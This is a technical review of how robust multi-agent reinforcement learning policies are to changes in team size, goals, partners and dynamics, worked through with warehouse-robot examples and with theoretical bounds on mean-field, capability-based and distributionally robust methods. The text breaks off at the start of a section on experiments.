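# Reliability of multi-agent reinforcement learning when team size, goals or conditions change

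## What can change in a team of learning agents, and when

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error to act in a shared environment. An agent may be a robot, a vehicle or a unit in a computer game. At each step, it receives an observation, picks an action and gets a numerical reward from the environment. A learning algorithm uses the reward to adjust the agent's *policy*, the rule that maps what the agent has observed to its next action. Researchers usually train and score a team with the same number of agents, goal and conditions. The team's average return (the sum of rewards over a run) or win rate in this training setting is its *nominal score*. This score does not measure how well the team performs when it loses machines, takes on new goals or works with unfamiliar agents, as happens in real systems.

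The Multi-Robot Warehouse (RWARE), a simulated grid world released with *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020), is a convenient example. Its robots find requested shelves, carry them to a workstation and put them back. A robot can move forward, turn, and load or unload a shelf, and it observes only the 3×3 block of cells around it. Reward comes only with a completed delivery, so a robot must take a long sequence of correct actions before it gets any. One of the tasks in *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025) puts four robots in a 10×20 warehouse on the "hard" setting. This setting has half as many open requests as robots, according to *Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), so two shelves are requested at a time.

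Suppose the four robots have trained together and deliver well. The team size can then change because one breaks down or the operator buys a fifth, and the old division of the aisles no longer fits. The goal can change, for example if urgent orders now count double. The operator can also rebuild the floor, which *Learning Task Embeddings for Teamwork Adaptation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) simulates with shelf blocks of different heights. That study also gives each robot a 5×5 view instead of 3×3, which amounts to a change of sensors, so its scores are not directly comparable with those of the 2020 version. A stranger can also replace one of the four, perhaps a robot from another supplier or a person. These changes are ordinary. In *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse Logistics with Robotic and Human Co-Workers*, Krnjaic and Steleac (2022) consider a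 warehouse where dozens of robots work with human pickers, and they list size, layout, and the number and types of workers among the features that vary between configurations.

Changing one thing at a time is hard. By default, the simulator keeps as many open requests as there are robots, so adding a fifth robot also adds a fifth request. If deliveries per robot hold steady, the extra request may explain it. To test the effect of team size alone, an experimenter has to override the default and set a fixed number of requests.

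### The model behind the example

The standard mathematical model of a cooperating team is the *decentralised partially observable Markov decision process*, or Dec-POMDP. "Decentralised" means that each agent acts on its own information, "partially observable" means that this information doesn't reveal the full state of the world, and "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the agents' actions. In *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, Amato (2024) writes the model as a tuple of nine elements, ⟨I, S, {Aᵢ}, T, R, {Oᵢ}, O, H, γ⟩.

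| Element | Meaning | In the warehouse | A change that alters it |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | the finite set of n agents | the four robots | a robot joins or leaves |
| S | the possible states, with a distribution b₀ over starting states | positions of robots and shelves, open requests | a new floor plan |
| Aᵢ | the actions open to agent i | move, turn, load or unload | a robot with other equipment |
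| T(s, a, s′) | the probability that joint action a leads from state s to s′ | where a move ends, which shelf comes up next | slipping wheels, moved shelves |
| R(s, a) | the team's immediate reward | 1 for each delivery | a new goal |
| Oᵢ | the observations agent i can receive | the possible contents of its view | a wider or narrower view |
| O(o \| a, s′) | the probability of joint observation o after action a leads to s′ | how faithfully the sensors report | noise, a dead sensor |
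| H, γ | the number of steps, and a discount on later rewards | the length of a run | longer operation |

Each robot keeps a history hᵢ of its own past actions and observations. Its local policy πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) gives the probability of each action after that history, and the joint policy is the product of the local ones:

π(a | h) = π₁(a₁ | h₁) × π₂(a₂ | h₂) × … × πₙ(aₙ | hₙ).

The product form means that no robot can act on what another has seen. The goal of training is to find the joint policy that maximizes the expected sum of discounted rewards, R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …, up to the horizon H.

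A new goal changes R and can leave everything else the same. Adding or removing a member of I requires new versions of T, R and O, because all three take the joint action as an input. With five commands per robot, four robots have 5⁴ = 625 joint actions and five robots have 3,125. But an individual policy may keep the same inputs and outputs. For example, those of a robot with a 3×3 view are the same whether it has three teammates or four. One can then copy the old network onto the fifth robot and run it, though whether the robot does anything useful has to be tested.

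A change of partner is odd in that it alters no element of the tuple. The floor, the reward and the sensors are as before, and only one factor in the product above is different. From the standpoint of robot 1, however, the world has changed, because the others' policies help to determine what follows from its own actions. If a₋₁ stands for the actions of the other robots and h₋₁ for their histories, the chance that robot 1's action a₁ leads from s to s′ is

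Σ π₋₁(a₋₁ | h₋₁) · T(s, (a₁, a₋₁), s′), summed over all a₋₁.

Replacing a partner changes this sum but not T. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) use the same idea to train agents in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. They build a model of a human player into the environment and let the agent learn as if the human were part of the dynamics.

They also explain why an unexpected partner hurts a cooperating agent more than a competing one. In their example of a zero-sum game, an agent plans for a perfect opponent and expects a reward of 3. The human opponent makes a mistake that benefits the agent, which gets 7 instead. In the game with a common payoff, the agent assumes its human teammate will act sensibly and expects 8. The human makes a mistake again, but this time it hurts both players, who each get 1, the worst outcome available.

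A *shift* usually occurs between a *source condition*, where the policy trained, and a *target condition*, where it is tested or used. A shift can also occur during training or in the middle of a run. The Dec-POMDP as written cannot represent a robot that joins halfway through a run, because the set of agents, I, is fixed from the first step. Researchers model such changes with *open agent systems*. *Challenges in Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Agent Systems* (2025) describes these as systems in which agents, tasks and types of agent come and go over time.

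### Training together, acting apart

Most algorithms for cooperative teams use *centralised training with decentralised execution* (CTDE). The robots train in a simulator, where the software has access to everything, and then act in the warehouse on their own observations. Amato says that, as far as he knows, nobody has formally defined CTDE; he takes it to cover any information or coordination that is available during learning but not afterwards. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes the learning algorithm, which has access to central information under CTDE, from the agents, which do not.

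Many CTDE methods also use *parameter sharing*, which means one network for all agents. Every robot's experience improves the same network, and the robots still behave differently because their histories differ. Designers often add an agent's index to the input so that the copies can specialise. A shared network without indices runs on any number of identical robots, but if the network was trained with indices 1 to 4, adding a fifth robot introduces an index that was absent from training.

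Experiments on shifts often use the same few algorithms. Two build on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a single-agent method that limits how far one update can move the policy. *Independent PPO* (IPPO) applies PPO to each agent and evaluates its actions using only that agent's local history. *Multi-agent PPO* (MAPPO) evaluates them with a *centralised critic*, a network that estimates during training how much reward the whole team can expect. *QMIX* learns a separate value estimate for each agent's actions and combines them in a mixing network whose output never falls when an individual estimate rises. Agents that each pick their own highest-valued action therefore also pick the best joint action under the combined estimate. *MADDPG* (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient) pairs centralised critics with policies that output continuous actions, such as a steering angle, and allows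 competing agents with different rewards.

The critic and the mixing network are used only during training. If a warehouse loses a robot, the others can keep running their policies without any change to either one. But if the operator wants the team to resume learning, a critic or mixer with inputs for exactly four robots must be rebuilt.

### Two test games

Much of the evidence comes from two games. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) uses the combat part of the strategy game StarCraft II, without the buildings and economy, and gives every unit on one side its own learning agent. The agents learn *micromanagement*, the fine control of individual units. The game's scripted AI commands the enemy and orders an attack at the start of each battle. A unit sees other units within a radius of 9 but can shoot only within a radius of 6, so it has to approach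 before it fires. A battle ends when one side is dead or time runs out, and running out of time counts as a defeat. The main measure is the share of battles won, but the default training reward also counts damage and kills. Good play involves skills such as concentrating fire on one enemy without wasting shots on a unit that is about to die.

The benchmark, known as SMAC, has fourteen scenarios with 2 to 27 allied units. Each scenario fixes both armies, such as five marines against six or two colossi against 64 zerglings. Team size matters more directly here than in the warehouse because an agent attacks by choosing a specific target, so its list of actions grows with the enemy army, from 7 in the smallest scenario to 70 in the largest. A plain network trained against five enemies has no output for attacking a sixth. The allied team shrinks during a battle as units die, so agents get some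 practice with losses, but always from the same starting line-up. Samvelyan and colleagues point out that an agent cannot tell a dead teammate from one that is out of sight. Some newer work, including *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), uses a simplified version called SMAX.

The other game is Overcooked, which Carroll and colleagues adapted from a commercial video game. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and serve it. Each serving earns both players 20 points. Each cook has six actions: moving in four directions, waiting, and an "interact" action whose effect depends on what the cook is facing. Both players see the whole kitchen, so the main difficulty is coordinating with the partner. The original study has five layouts. In *Cramped Room*, the cooks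 mostly have to avoid bumping into each other. *Forced Coordination* separates them so that neither can serve a dish alone. In *Counter Circuit*, pairs do better if they pass onions across the counter instead of carrying them round it, a convention that an unfamiliar partner may well not share.

### Learning again, or behaving differently

After the fifth robot joins the warehouse, the team can adapt in two ways. In *adaptation during learning*, the operator lets training continue, and an algorithm updates the parameters of the policies. In *adaptation at execution*, the parameters stay frozen and the robots change their behaviour only through what they observe and remember. This is possible because each policy πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) is a function of the history, which differs from day to day. A robot that has twice met a newcomer in the left aisle can turn right the third time, provided that training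 produced a policy with that response. Adaptation at execution therefore requires memory. Some researchers use policies that depend only on the latest observation, and Amato warns that these can be arbitrarily worse than policies that use the history. Such a policy cannot tell a new partner from an old one unless a single observation shows the difference.

A finer scale comes from Hu, Hady and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptability in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a review of the field whose revised version grades the response to a shift by its cost:

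- *Zero-shot reuse*: the old policy runs in the target condition with fixed parameters and no data from that condition.
- *Context conditioning*: the parameters stay fixed, but the policy receives information about the new condition, such as a task description or a numerical code inferred from early observations.
- *Fine-tuning*: training continues from the old policy with data from the target condition.
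- *Retraining*: the team learns anew under the target condition.

Fine-tuning is the first level on the scale at which a team adapts during learning rather than at execution. The two levels before it are harder to distinguish, because any policy with a memory starts to collect information about its new surroundings as soon as it acts. Still, the scale helps avoid the common mistake of comparing teams by score alone. Two teams may reach the same score with five robots, one immediately and the other after a week of further training, but an operator who cannot close the warehouse for a week can use only the first.

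Hu and colleagues also use the term *learning adaptability* to mean whether a training method can be applied at all when its usual assumptions fail. An example is whether QMIX still trains well when started afresh with forty robots, or with robots that act at different speeds. The term does not refer to adaptation during learning, and no policy carries over from one setting to the other. They call the reuse of a trained policy *policy adaptability*. This distinction matters for claims in applied work. Krnjaic and Steleac write that MARL suits diverse warehouse configurations because agents can learn from experience how to cooperate. That supports using the training method in different warehouses, but it does not show that a policy trained in one warehouse would work in another.

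The review rates nine families of methods on seven requirements, including growing teams, competitive tasks and training spread over separate machines. The ratings (suitable, partly suitable or incompatible) are judgements based on the literature, not measurements, and they do not always match the surrounding text. The text describes CTDE methods as fundamentally misaligned with competitive tasks, but the table marks centralised critics, a CTDE family, as suitable for them. The table seems closer to the truth, because MADDPG belongs to that family and handles competing agents. The 2025 version also describes networked methods, in which agents exchange messages with their neighbours, as effective for cooperation in large systems, but marks them as incompatible with cooperative tasks.

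The boundaries between the families are also disputed. Hu and colleagues class IPPO as independent learning, which gets full marks in all seven columns, including the one for distributed training. Amato classes IPPO as CTDE because its agents normally share one network during training, and he adds that methods that share networks cannot train online in a decentralised way. The top mark for distributed training therefore applies only to IPPO without parameter sharing. The table is useful as a list of hypotheses about where each method might fail, but it is weak support for choosing one.

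The 2025 version of the paper presented adaptability as a way to judge the reliability of MARL algorithms, and held that a strong method should generalise across many environments with minimal adjustment. The revised version says that adaptability is not a universal requirement. This position is more defensible, because an operator who will only ever run four identical robots on one floor loses nothing if their policies fail with five. The revised version also proposes a five-part protocol for stating what a test changes and what response it permits.

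### What different kinds of evidence can show

A proof holds for every system that meets its assumptions, which no number of experiments can show. Amato gives the classic example that finding an optimal joint policy for a finite Dec-POMDP with a finite horizon is NEXP-complete. This means roughly that the effort can grow doubly exponentially with the size of the problem, whatever the algorithm. But the result concerns only the worst case and exact optimality, so it doesn't establish how hard a particular warehouse problem is or how good an imperfect policy might be.

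Controlled experiments can isolate a cause. Carroll and colleagues took agents that had trained only with copies of themselves and tested them on the same five layouts, either with such a copy or with a model that imitates human play. Scores fell sharply with the human model. Some of the fall was unavoidable, because that model plays less well than a trained agent. To see what score was achievable with it, the researchers trained a further agent with that model as its partner. The self-trained agents scored well below this further agent, so part of the fall came from their own habits. Tests with real people in place of the model showed the same pattern, though less strongly.

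Researchers who have many trained teams can check whether nominal scores correlate with how well the teams handle disturbances. Performance while a disturbance or shift is present is usually called *robustness*, and performance after it has ended, starting from the state it left behind, is usually called *resilience*. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines both. An operator can use such a correlation to judge whether the nominal score is a useful guide when choosing between teams. The correlation does not establish that raising the score makes a team sturdier, since longer training or better settings might improve both. It may also disappear under disturbances that the researchers did not try.

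An audit examines the test instead of the policy. The list of SMAC scenarios shows that each has a fixed line-up, so a win rate with five marines gives no information about performance with six. This conclusion is about as firm as a proof and requires no computing time, but an audit cannot determine how well a policy would perform with six marines.

Logs from a working fleet of warehouse robots record breakdowns, unusual orders and human coworkers in combinations that no simulator includes, and one well-documented failure is enough to refute a claim that something never happens. But causes are hard to separate in these logs because many conditions can change at once. If deliveries drop in the week when a robot fails, the shelves are moved and a new shift of pickers starts, the log alone rarely shows which change was responsible, and there is no second warehouse for comparison in which only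 the robot failed.

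## What theory guarantees when teams, goals or dynamics change

Most theorems about changed conditions take the same form: if the target condition is within some distance of the source condition, the return changes by at most a constant times that distance. An operator can use such a bound only if the real change is small by the theorem's measure of distance and the constant is small enough. For example, if the return can only range from 0 to 10, a bound of 12 on the change is useless because the return can't change by more than 10 anyway.

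### Adding or removing interchangeable agents

*Mean-field* theory describes a large team by the share of agents in each state and the share taking each action. Each agent responds only to these shares, not to particular agents. With infinitely many agents, the shares stop fluctuating randomly and become predictable, so it is enough to study one representative agent.

Gu, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Mean-Field Controls with Q-learning for Cooperative MARL*, bound the distance between a finite team and this limit. Let v_N(π) be the discounted return per agent when N identical agents all follow policy π, and v_∞(π) its value in the infinite team. Under conditions discussed below,

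|v_N(π) − v_∞(π)| ≤ C/√N,

where C does not depend on N.

The square root comes from sampling. Given the current state, the agents draw their actions independently, so the fraction that turns left fluctuates like the fraction of heads in N coin tosses. *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also gives an error of order 1/√N for an average over N agents. *Can Mean Field Control (MFC) Approximate Cooperative Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning (MARL)* (2022) bounds the error in a single step. The gap between actual and expected action shares, summed over the actions, is on average at most √(|U|/N), where |U| is the number of actions. With five actions, this bound is 1.12 for 4 robots and 0.11 for 400, and the largest possible gap is 2. The error carries over to later steps because the action shares affect every agent's next transition.

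Gu and colleagues compare a finite team with an infinite one. To compare teams of N₁ and N₂ agents, one can go through the infinite team and apply the triangle inequality:

|v_N₁(π) − v_N₂(π)| ≤ |v_N₁(π) − v_∞(π)| + |v_∞(π) − v_N₂(π)| ≤ C(1/√N₁ + 1/√N₂).

The loss from reusing the old team's best policy can be twice this amount, because that policy may lose this amount when the team size changes and the best policy for the new size may gain as much. The values in the table are for C = 1 and a return per agent between 0 and 1.

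| Change in team size | Bound on the change in one policy's return | Bound on the loss from reusing the old best policy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 5 | 0.95 | 1.89 |
| 4 to 18 | 0.74 | 1.47 |
| 100 to 400 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

The theory gives small teams almost no guarantee. Adding one robot to a team of four gives a worse bound than adding fourteen, and even keeping the team at four gives a bound of 1.0. This happens because the bound compares team sizes indirectly, through an infinitely large team. These numbers are therefore not evidence that policies transfer badly between small teams, a question that needs experiments.

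The derivation also requires both teams to start with the same share of agents in each state. Teams of 100 and 400 can do that easily, but teams of four and five robots can do it only if all nine robots start in the same state. Otherwise, the bound needs an extra term for the difference.

Setting C = 1 is also far too optimistic. Mondal, Agarwal and colleagues prove the same rate differently and with smaller constants in *On the Approximation of Cooperative Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning (MARL)* (2021). They also found an error in an early version of the paper by Gu and colleagues, who corrected it. The last line of the corrected proof still seems to omit a factor of one plus the policy's sensitivity to the crowd, which would change C but not the rate.

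For a single class of agents, the constant of Mondal and colleagues is

C = C_R √|U| / (1 − γ) + C_P · S_R/(S_P − 1) · (√|X| + √|U|) · [1/(1 − γS_P) − 1/(1 − γ)].

Here |X| is the number of states an agent can be in. M_R is the largest reward in absolute value, and L_R, L_P and L_Q are *Lipschitz constants*: they limit how fast the reward, the transition probabilities and the policy can change as the crowd's distribution changes. The other symbols combine these:

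- C_R = M_R + L_R
- C_P = 2 + L_P
- S_R = M_R(1 + L_Q) + L_R(2 + L_Q)
- S_P = (1 + L_Q) + L_P(2 + L_Q)

In the easiest case, team members do not affect each other, so their return per agent is the same for every N and the true error is zero. As all three Lipschitz constants shrink to zero, the formula becomes √|U|/(1 − γ) + 2(√|X| + √|U|)γ/(1 − γ)². With 4 states, 4 actions, rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.9, this comes to 740. Two returns can differ by at most 20 in this example, so the bound gives no information until the team has more than 1,369 members.

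The theorem also requires γS_P to be below 1, because errors grow by a factor of up to S_P at each step and the discount has to shrink them faster. At γ = 0.99, L_Q must stay below about 0.0101, even if the crowd has no effect on the transitions. The policy can then shift only about one percentage point of probability between its actions, however much the crowd changes. The guarantee for changed team size therefore covers almost no policies that adapt to the crowd at execution, such as one that sends a robot along another route when its aisle fills up. Gu and colleagues' condition has the same consequence.

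Both proofs also assume *scale invariance*, which means that rewards and transitions may depend on the shares of agents in each state but not on N itself. The warehouse breaks this assumption. With half the fleet in the left aisle, fifty robots from a team of a hundred will block each other, but two robots from a team of four won't.

Mondal and colleagues' main result covers teams with K classes of agents. If agents respond to the whole population's distribution over states and classes, the factor 1/√N becomes (Σ√N_k)/N, where N_k is the size of class k. If the classes are equal in size, this is √(K/N). For a hundred agents in four equal classes, the factor is therefore 0.2 instead of 0.1. If every agent has its own class, the factor is 1 at any team size.

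A second version applies when agents respond to each class separately. Its factor is Σ 1/√N_k. For a team of one human picker and 99 robots, this is 1.10, compared with 0.11 in the first version, because the picker's class of one contributes 1. The first version assumes that the picker's effect on the robots fades as the fleet grows. In the second, the effect persists, as it would if the picker had to handle every order.

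### Replacing agents with more or less capable ones

Mahajan, Samvelyan and colleagues (2022), in *Generalization in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, drop the assumption that agents are interchangeable. They describe each agent by a capability vector cᵢ with d entries that add up to 1, for example 0.6 for speed and 0.4 for lifting. Each agent also has an influence weight aᵢ, and the weights of the team add up to 1. The main assumption is that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in the capabilities. For rewards this means

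R(s) = Σ aᵢ ⟨cᵢ, W_R s⟩, summed over the agents,

where W_R s lists the reward that state s would bring to a team of pure specialists in each capability.

If agent n leaves and the other weights are scaled up to add to 1 again, the best achievable return changes by at most aₙ · D · G. D is the gap between the leaver and the weighted average of the others, on the capability where they differ most. The remaining factor is

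G = (s_max + γ d V_mid) / (γ(1 − γ)),

in which s_max is the largest sum of the entries of W_R s (in absolute value) and V_mid is half the best return available from any state. The bound for a newcomer has the same form. When one agent replaces another with the same influence, D is the gap between the two.

In a team of four robots with equal influence and two capabilities, suppose each capability can earn up to 1 per step, so that s_max = 2. At γ = 0.9, the best return is at most 10, V_mid is at most 5, and G is about 122. Three of the robots are balanced (0.5 and 0.5). If the fourth has 0.6 and 0.4, then D = 0.1 and its departure changes the best return by at most 3.1. If it has 0.9 and 0.1, the bound is 12.2, which is more than the maximum possible return. At γ = 0.99, the bound is 255 even for the robot with 0.6 and 0.4, although the best return is at most 100.

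These figures concern the best return after the team has relearned. Reusing the old optimal policy zero-shot can lose twice as much, or 6.1 out of 10 when a robot with capabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 replaces a balanced one. Another theorem shows that if a team's estimates of its members' capabilities are off by at most ε on any entry, acting optimally on those estimates loses at most 2εG. In the example, this bound is 2.4 for an error of 0.01 and 12.2 for an error of 0.05, so a robot that infers a newcomer's strengths by watching it would have to be very accurate for the bound to be useful.

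If all four robots are identical, D is 0, and by the theorem the best return doesn't change when one leaves. In a busy warehouse, however, three robots deliver less than four. The model leaves out this difference because its weights always add up to 1, so the team enters the equations only as an average. It suits tasks that depend on the mix of skills but not on the number of robots. The mean-field theorems assume scale invariance, so both theories of changing team size exclude a direct effect of size by assumption.

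Linearity also rules out thresholds. If a heavy shelf needs one robot with a lifting capability of at least 0.8, a team whose average is 0.6 might or might not have one. Mahajan and colleagues allow for some misfit, but a threshold causes a large one. In the example, the bound grows by 1.2 if the linear model is off by at most 0.01 for both rewards and transition probabilities, and by 12.2 if it is off by at most 0.1.

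### Preparing for the worst dynamics

The bounds so far describe what happens to a policy that was trained without any thought of change. *Robust Markov games* put the change into the training objective. The designer chooses an *uncertainty set* 𝒫 of possible transition models around the nominal model, which is the one the agents train in. For a cooperative team, the objective is

max over π of min over P in 𝒫 of V_P(π),

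where V_P(π) is the return of policy π under model P. The team looks for the policy whose worst return over the set is highest.

Suppose a robot chooses between two aisles, and its earnings depend on where the next requests come from.

| | Requests mostly from the west | Requests mostly from the east |
|---|---|---|
| Aisle A | 10 | 2 |
| Aisle B | 6 | 5 |

A robot trained on western requests picks aisle A and earns 10. If both patterns are in the uncertainty set, the worst cases are 2 for A and 5 for B, so the robust choice is B. It gives up 4 when requests do come from the west. (Mixing the two aisles doesn't help, since any time spent in A lowers the return under eastern requests.)

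The answer depends on which probabilities the set includes. If the eastern pattern has probability q, aisle A earns 10 − 8q on average and aisle B earns 6 − q, so A is better until q reaches 4/7. If the designer allows q up to 0.3, the worst-case averages are 7.6 for A and 5.7 for B, so the robust robot picks A, as the ordinary one does.

Qu, Yeh and colleagues (2026) study this objective under CTDE in *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization*. They prove that if the test environment is in the uncertainty set, the true value of every joint action is at least its robust value. The proof requires the exact robust values. The guarantee doesn't cover environments outside the set, and nobody can check whether a warehouse that hasn't been built yet will fall inside it.

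They also show that a team does not become robust just because each member guards against its own worst case. We can see why by adding a second robot to the aisle example, stationed in the east, that earns 0 when requests come from the west and 20 when they come from the east. The first robot's own worst case is still eastern requests, so it would pick B. But the team's worst case is now western requests, when it earns 10 with aisle A and 6 with aisle B, so the robust joint action uses A. Qu and colleagues instead evaluate every agent under the single model that is worst for the team. They prove that this works with QMIX and two related methods if the factorisation is exact for every model in the set.

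One of their uncertainty sets allows an arbitrary outcome with probability ρ at every step. If the worst outcome has value zero, the robust update is the ordinary one with γ(1 − ρ) in place of γ. With γ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.1, the discount factor falls to 0.891 and the effective planning horizon falls from 100 steps to about 9. The robust policy for this set is therefore the optimal policy in the nominal model with a lower discount factor. The guarantee holds, but it comes from discounting future rewards more heavily, without using any information about what might go wrong.

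An uncertainty set can also cover new partners, since they change the dynamics that robot 1 faces. If a replacement's action probabilities differ from the old partner's by at most ρ in every situation (in *total variation*, the largest difference in the probability of any event), robot 1's transition probabilities also differ by at most ρ. If robot 1 prepared for an uncertainty set of radius ρ, it is covered as far as the dynamics are concerned. But a partner who turns left wherever the old one turned right is at distance 1, the maximum. To cover that partner, robot 1 would have to prepare for almost any dynamics, and even the best achievable worst-case performance is likely to be poor.

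### What robustness costs in data

When agents have different rewards, the aim becomes a *robust equilibrium*, in which no agent can raise its own worst-case return by changing its policy alone. Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2026), in *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation*, compare how much data different methods need to get within ε of one. Let S be the number of states, H the length of an episode and σ the radius of the uncertainty set in total variation. Up to logarithmic factors,

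- any method needs at least about H³ · S · maxᵢAᵢ · min(1/σ, H) / ε² samples, even with a simulator that can be started from any state, where Aᵢ is the number of actions open to agent i;
- the best listed method that learns by acting and keeps a table of values needs at most about H³ · S · (A₁ × … × Aₙ) · min(1/σ, H) / ε².

For four robots with five commands each, the factor for actions is 5 in the lower bound and 625 in the upper bound. Adding a fifth robot increases only the upper bound's factor. The two bounds assume different access to data, so the gap between them doesn't prove that the exponential growth in data is avoidable. In both bounds, halving ε takes four times as much data.

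Unexpectedly, being more cautious by using a larger radius σ requires less data. In episodes of 100 steps, the last factor falls from 100 at σ = 0.01 to 10 at σ = 0.1. This is likely because pessimism shortens the horizon that matters, as seen above.

Ghosh and colleagues propose an algorithm, RoMEX-φ, that replaces the table with a class of candidate value functions. They measure its *robust regret*, the sum over K training episodes of the most any agent could gain in worst-case return by deviating. The main terms of their bound are

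d√K + H·d + H·B²·√(K·ι).

The coefficient d measures how well small errors on the collected data limit errors in worst-case predictions. B bounds the size of the training loss, and ι is a logarithm of the number of candidate functions and policies. The average gap per episode shrinks like 1/√K, so making the gap ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many episodes.

The bound does not explicitly depend on the number of states or joint actions, but it can still depend on them through ι. If the candidates include every deterministic policy, the logarithm of their number grows in proportion to the number of states. The algorithm also evaluates every candidate joint policy in every episode. With ten states, a single step and four robots with five commands each, there are 625¹⁰, or about 10²⁸, deterministic joint policies. When the candidate functions are full tables, the bound contains the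 square of the number of state and joint-action pairs, which is worse than the bound for the specialised method above.

Two further assumptions limit the theorem's practical use: the function classes must be finite, and an oracle must supply the equilibrium of a game built from all the candidate policies. Ghosh and colleagues leave neural networks to future work. Their experiment shows gains from robust training on a small game, but it gives each agent a separate neural network instead of running the analysed algorithm. It therefore supports the robust objective but not the regret bound.

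The uncertainty set is also limited to outcomes that can already occur under the nominal model, because an agent that learns from its own experience gets no data about anything else. If wheels sometimes slip in training but aisles are never blocked, the set can include more frequent wheel slip but not a blocked aisle.

### New goals and drifting payoffs

If the goal changes but the dynamics do not, and the reward changes by at most δ at any step, the return of every policy changes by at most δ/(1 − γ). The old optimal policy may lose that much and another policy may gain that much, so the old policy falls short of the new optimum by at most 2δ/(1 − γ).

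Suppose the warehouse team can earn at most 1 per step and γ = 0.99, so that no return exceeds 100. If the operator adjusts the reward for deliveries by up to 0.02, the old policy loses at most 4. If the operator stops rewarding deliveries to the north workstation and rewards only those to the south, δ is 1 and the bound is 200, which is more than the team could possibly lose. No proof could give a useful guarantee here, because a team that has only delivered to the north may earn nothing.

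If payoffs keep changing while the agents learn, the usual measure is *dynamic regret*, the learner's total shortfall against someone who picks the best action in every round. A single before-and-after comparison is no longer enough, and the robust regret above doesn't cover this case because its nominal model stays the same in all K episodes. A useful bound on dynamic regret must depend on how much the payoffs change. Let V be the total change, the sum of the largest change in any action's payoff from each round to the next.

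A simple strategy is to restart a learning algorithm at regular intervals. The algorithm *Hedge* keeps a weight for each of k actions and raises or lowers it according to the action's payoff. With payoffs between 0 and 1, its expected shortfall over B rounds, compared with the best single action, is at most √(B ln k / 2). Restarting every B rounds over T rounds gives T/B such shortfalls. The best action may also change within a block. But if payoffs move by at most v during the block, the action that was best at its start is never more than 2v behind the current best, which costs at most 2Bv per block. Adding up the blocks gives

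dynamic regret ≤ T · √(ln k / (2B)) + 2BV.

Shorter blocks let the algorithm react faster to change but make it discard more of what it has learned. With the best block length, the regret bound grows in proportion to T^(2/3) · V^(1/3), where T is the number of rounds and V is the total change, so eight times as much change doubles the bound. If V grows more slowly than T, the average regret per round goes to zero.

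With five actions, 10,000 rounds and a total change V of 1, blocks of 200 rounds give an average regret of at most 0.10 per round. This case covers a single large change, such as one rebuilt floor. For V = 100 and blocks of 8 rounds, the bound is 0.48. For V = 1,000, no block length gives a bound below 1, the largest possible regret per round. The operator has to know V roughly in advance to choose the block length.

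In a team, V includes changes in the partners' behavior as well as changes to the task, because an agent's payoffs depend on what its partners do and the partners are learning too. If three partners each shift one percentage point of probability between their actions in every round, an agent's payoffs can move by 0.03 per round, or 300 in total. The bound is then 0.69 per round with blocks of 4, even if the game itself never changes. Partners that learn more slowly make an agent's environment steadier, but they also react more slowly when the task changes.

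If agents stop learning at an equilibrium and no payoff then changes by more than δ, no agent can gain more than 2δ by deviating alone. This holds for any number of agents, but only for one-off decisions. Warehouse robots face a sequence of states, and an hour of bad decisions leaves shelves in the wrong places for the next hour. The simple form of dynamic regret above doesn't count such after-effects, so it doesn't guarantee resilience. Hedge also requires the payoff of every possible action, but a robot observes only the payoff of the action it took.

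### Shifts and networks outside the theorems

None of these results gives a useful guarantee when a sensor is dead or noisy, because they rely on information that a failed sensor removes. Gu and colleagues assume a central controller that sees the distribution of the whole population. Mahajan and colleagues analyse teams that observe the full state, and say that similar results hold if the agents' observations identify it. Qu and colleagues require that the agents' combined observations reveal the state, and Ghosh and colleagues list partial observation as future work.

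The theorems about team size also do not cover a robot that joins or leaves halfway through a run, because they compare two teams that each stay fixed from start to finish. In practice, small teams with specialised roles are not covered either, because the mean-field factor stays near 1 for them and the capability bound soon exceeds the range of possible returns.

Deep networks may also fail to meet the theorem's requirements. At γ = 0.99, the theorem needs policies with a Lipschitz constant below about 0.01, and nothing in ordinary training keeps it that low. Mondal and colleagues argue that their smoothness condition on policies holds in practice because networks have bounded weights, but bounded weights guarantee only that a network with smooth outputs has some finite constant. QMIX agents violate the condition outright if their value estimates depend on the crowd. They pick the action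 with the highest estimate, so a tiny change in the crowd can switch their choice abruptly, which no finite Lipschitz constant allows.

The reuse bounds for changed capabilities and goals also assume that the trained policy is optimal in the source condition. If it isn't, its shortfall must be added to the bound, and for a deep network the size of that shortfall is unknown. Mondal and colleagues point out that no proof shows that CTDE methods such as QMIX reach a global optimum in general. The mean-field bound avoids this problem because it holds for any sufficiently smooth policy, however poor. It limits how much the return per agent changes with team size, so a policy that performs badly with 100 agents will also perform badly with 400.

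## Experiments that change the number of agents after training

The mean-field bound guarantees almost nothing for teams of four or five, so only experiments can show whether a policy works at a new team size in that range. A network may be unable to process the new team's observations because they have the wrong length. Even if it can process them, the agents may coordinate badly.

### Getting a network to accept a new team

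The first layer of an ordinary network multiplies each number in the observation by a learned weight and adds up the results, so it needs a fixed number of inputs. If each of four robots observes the distance and direction to its three teammates, the layer has six inputs. A fifth robot adds two inputs for which the layer has no weights, and the program stops with an error. The list of actions can cause the same problem, as when StarCraft units need a separate attack action for every enemy.

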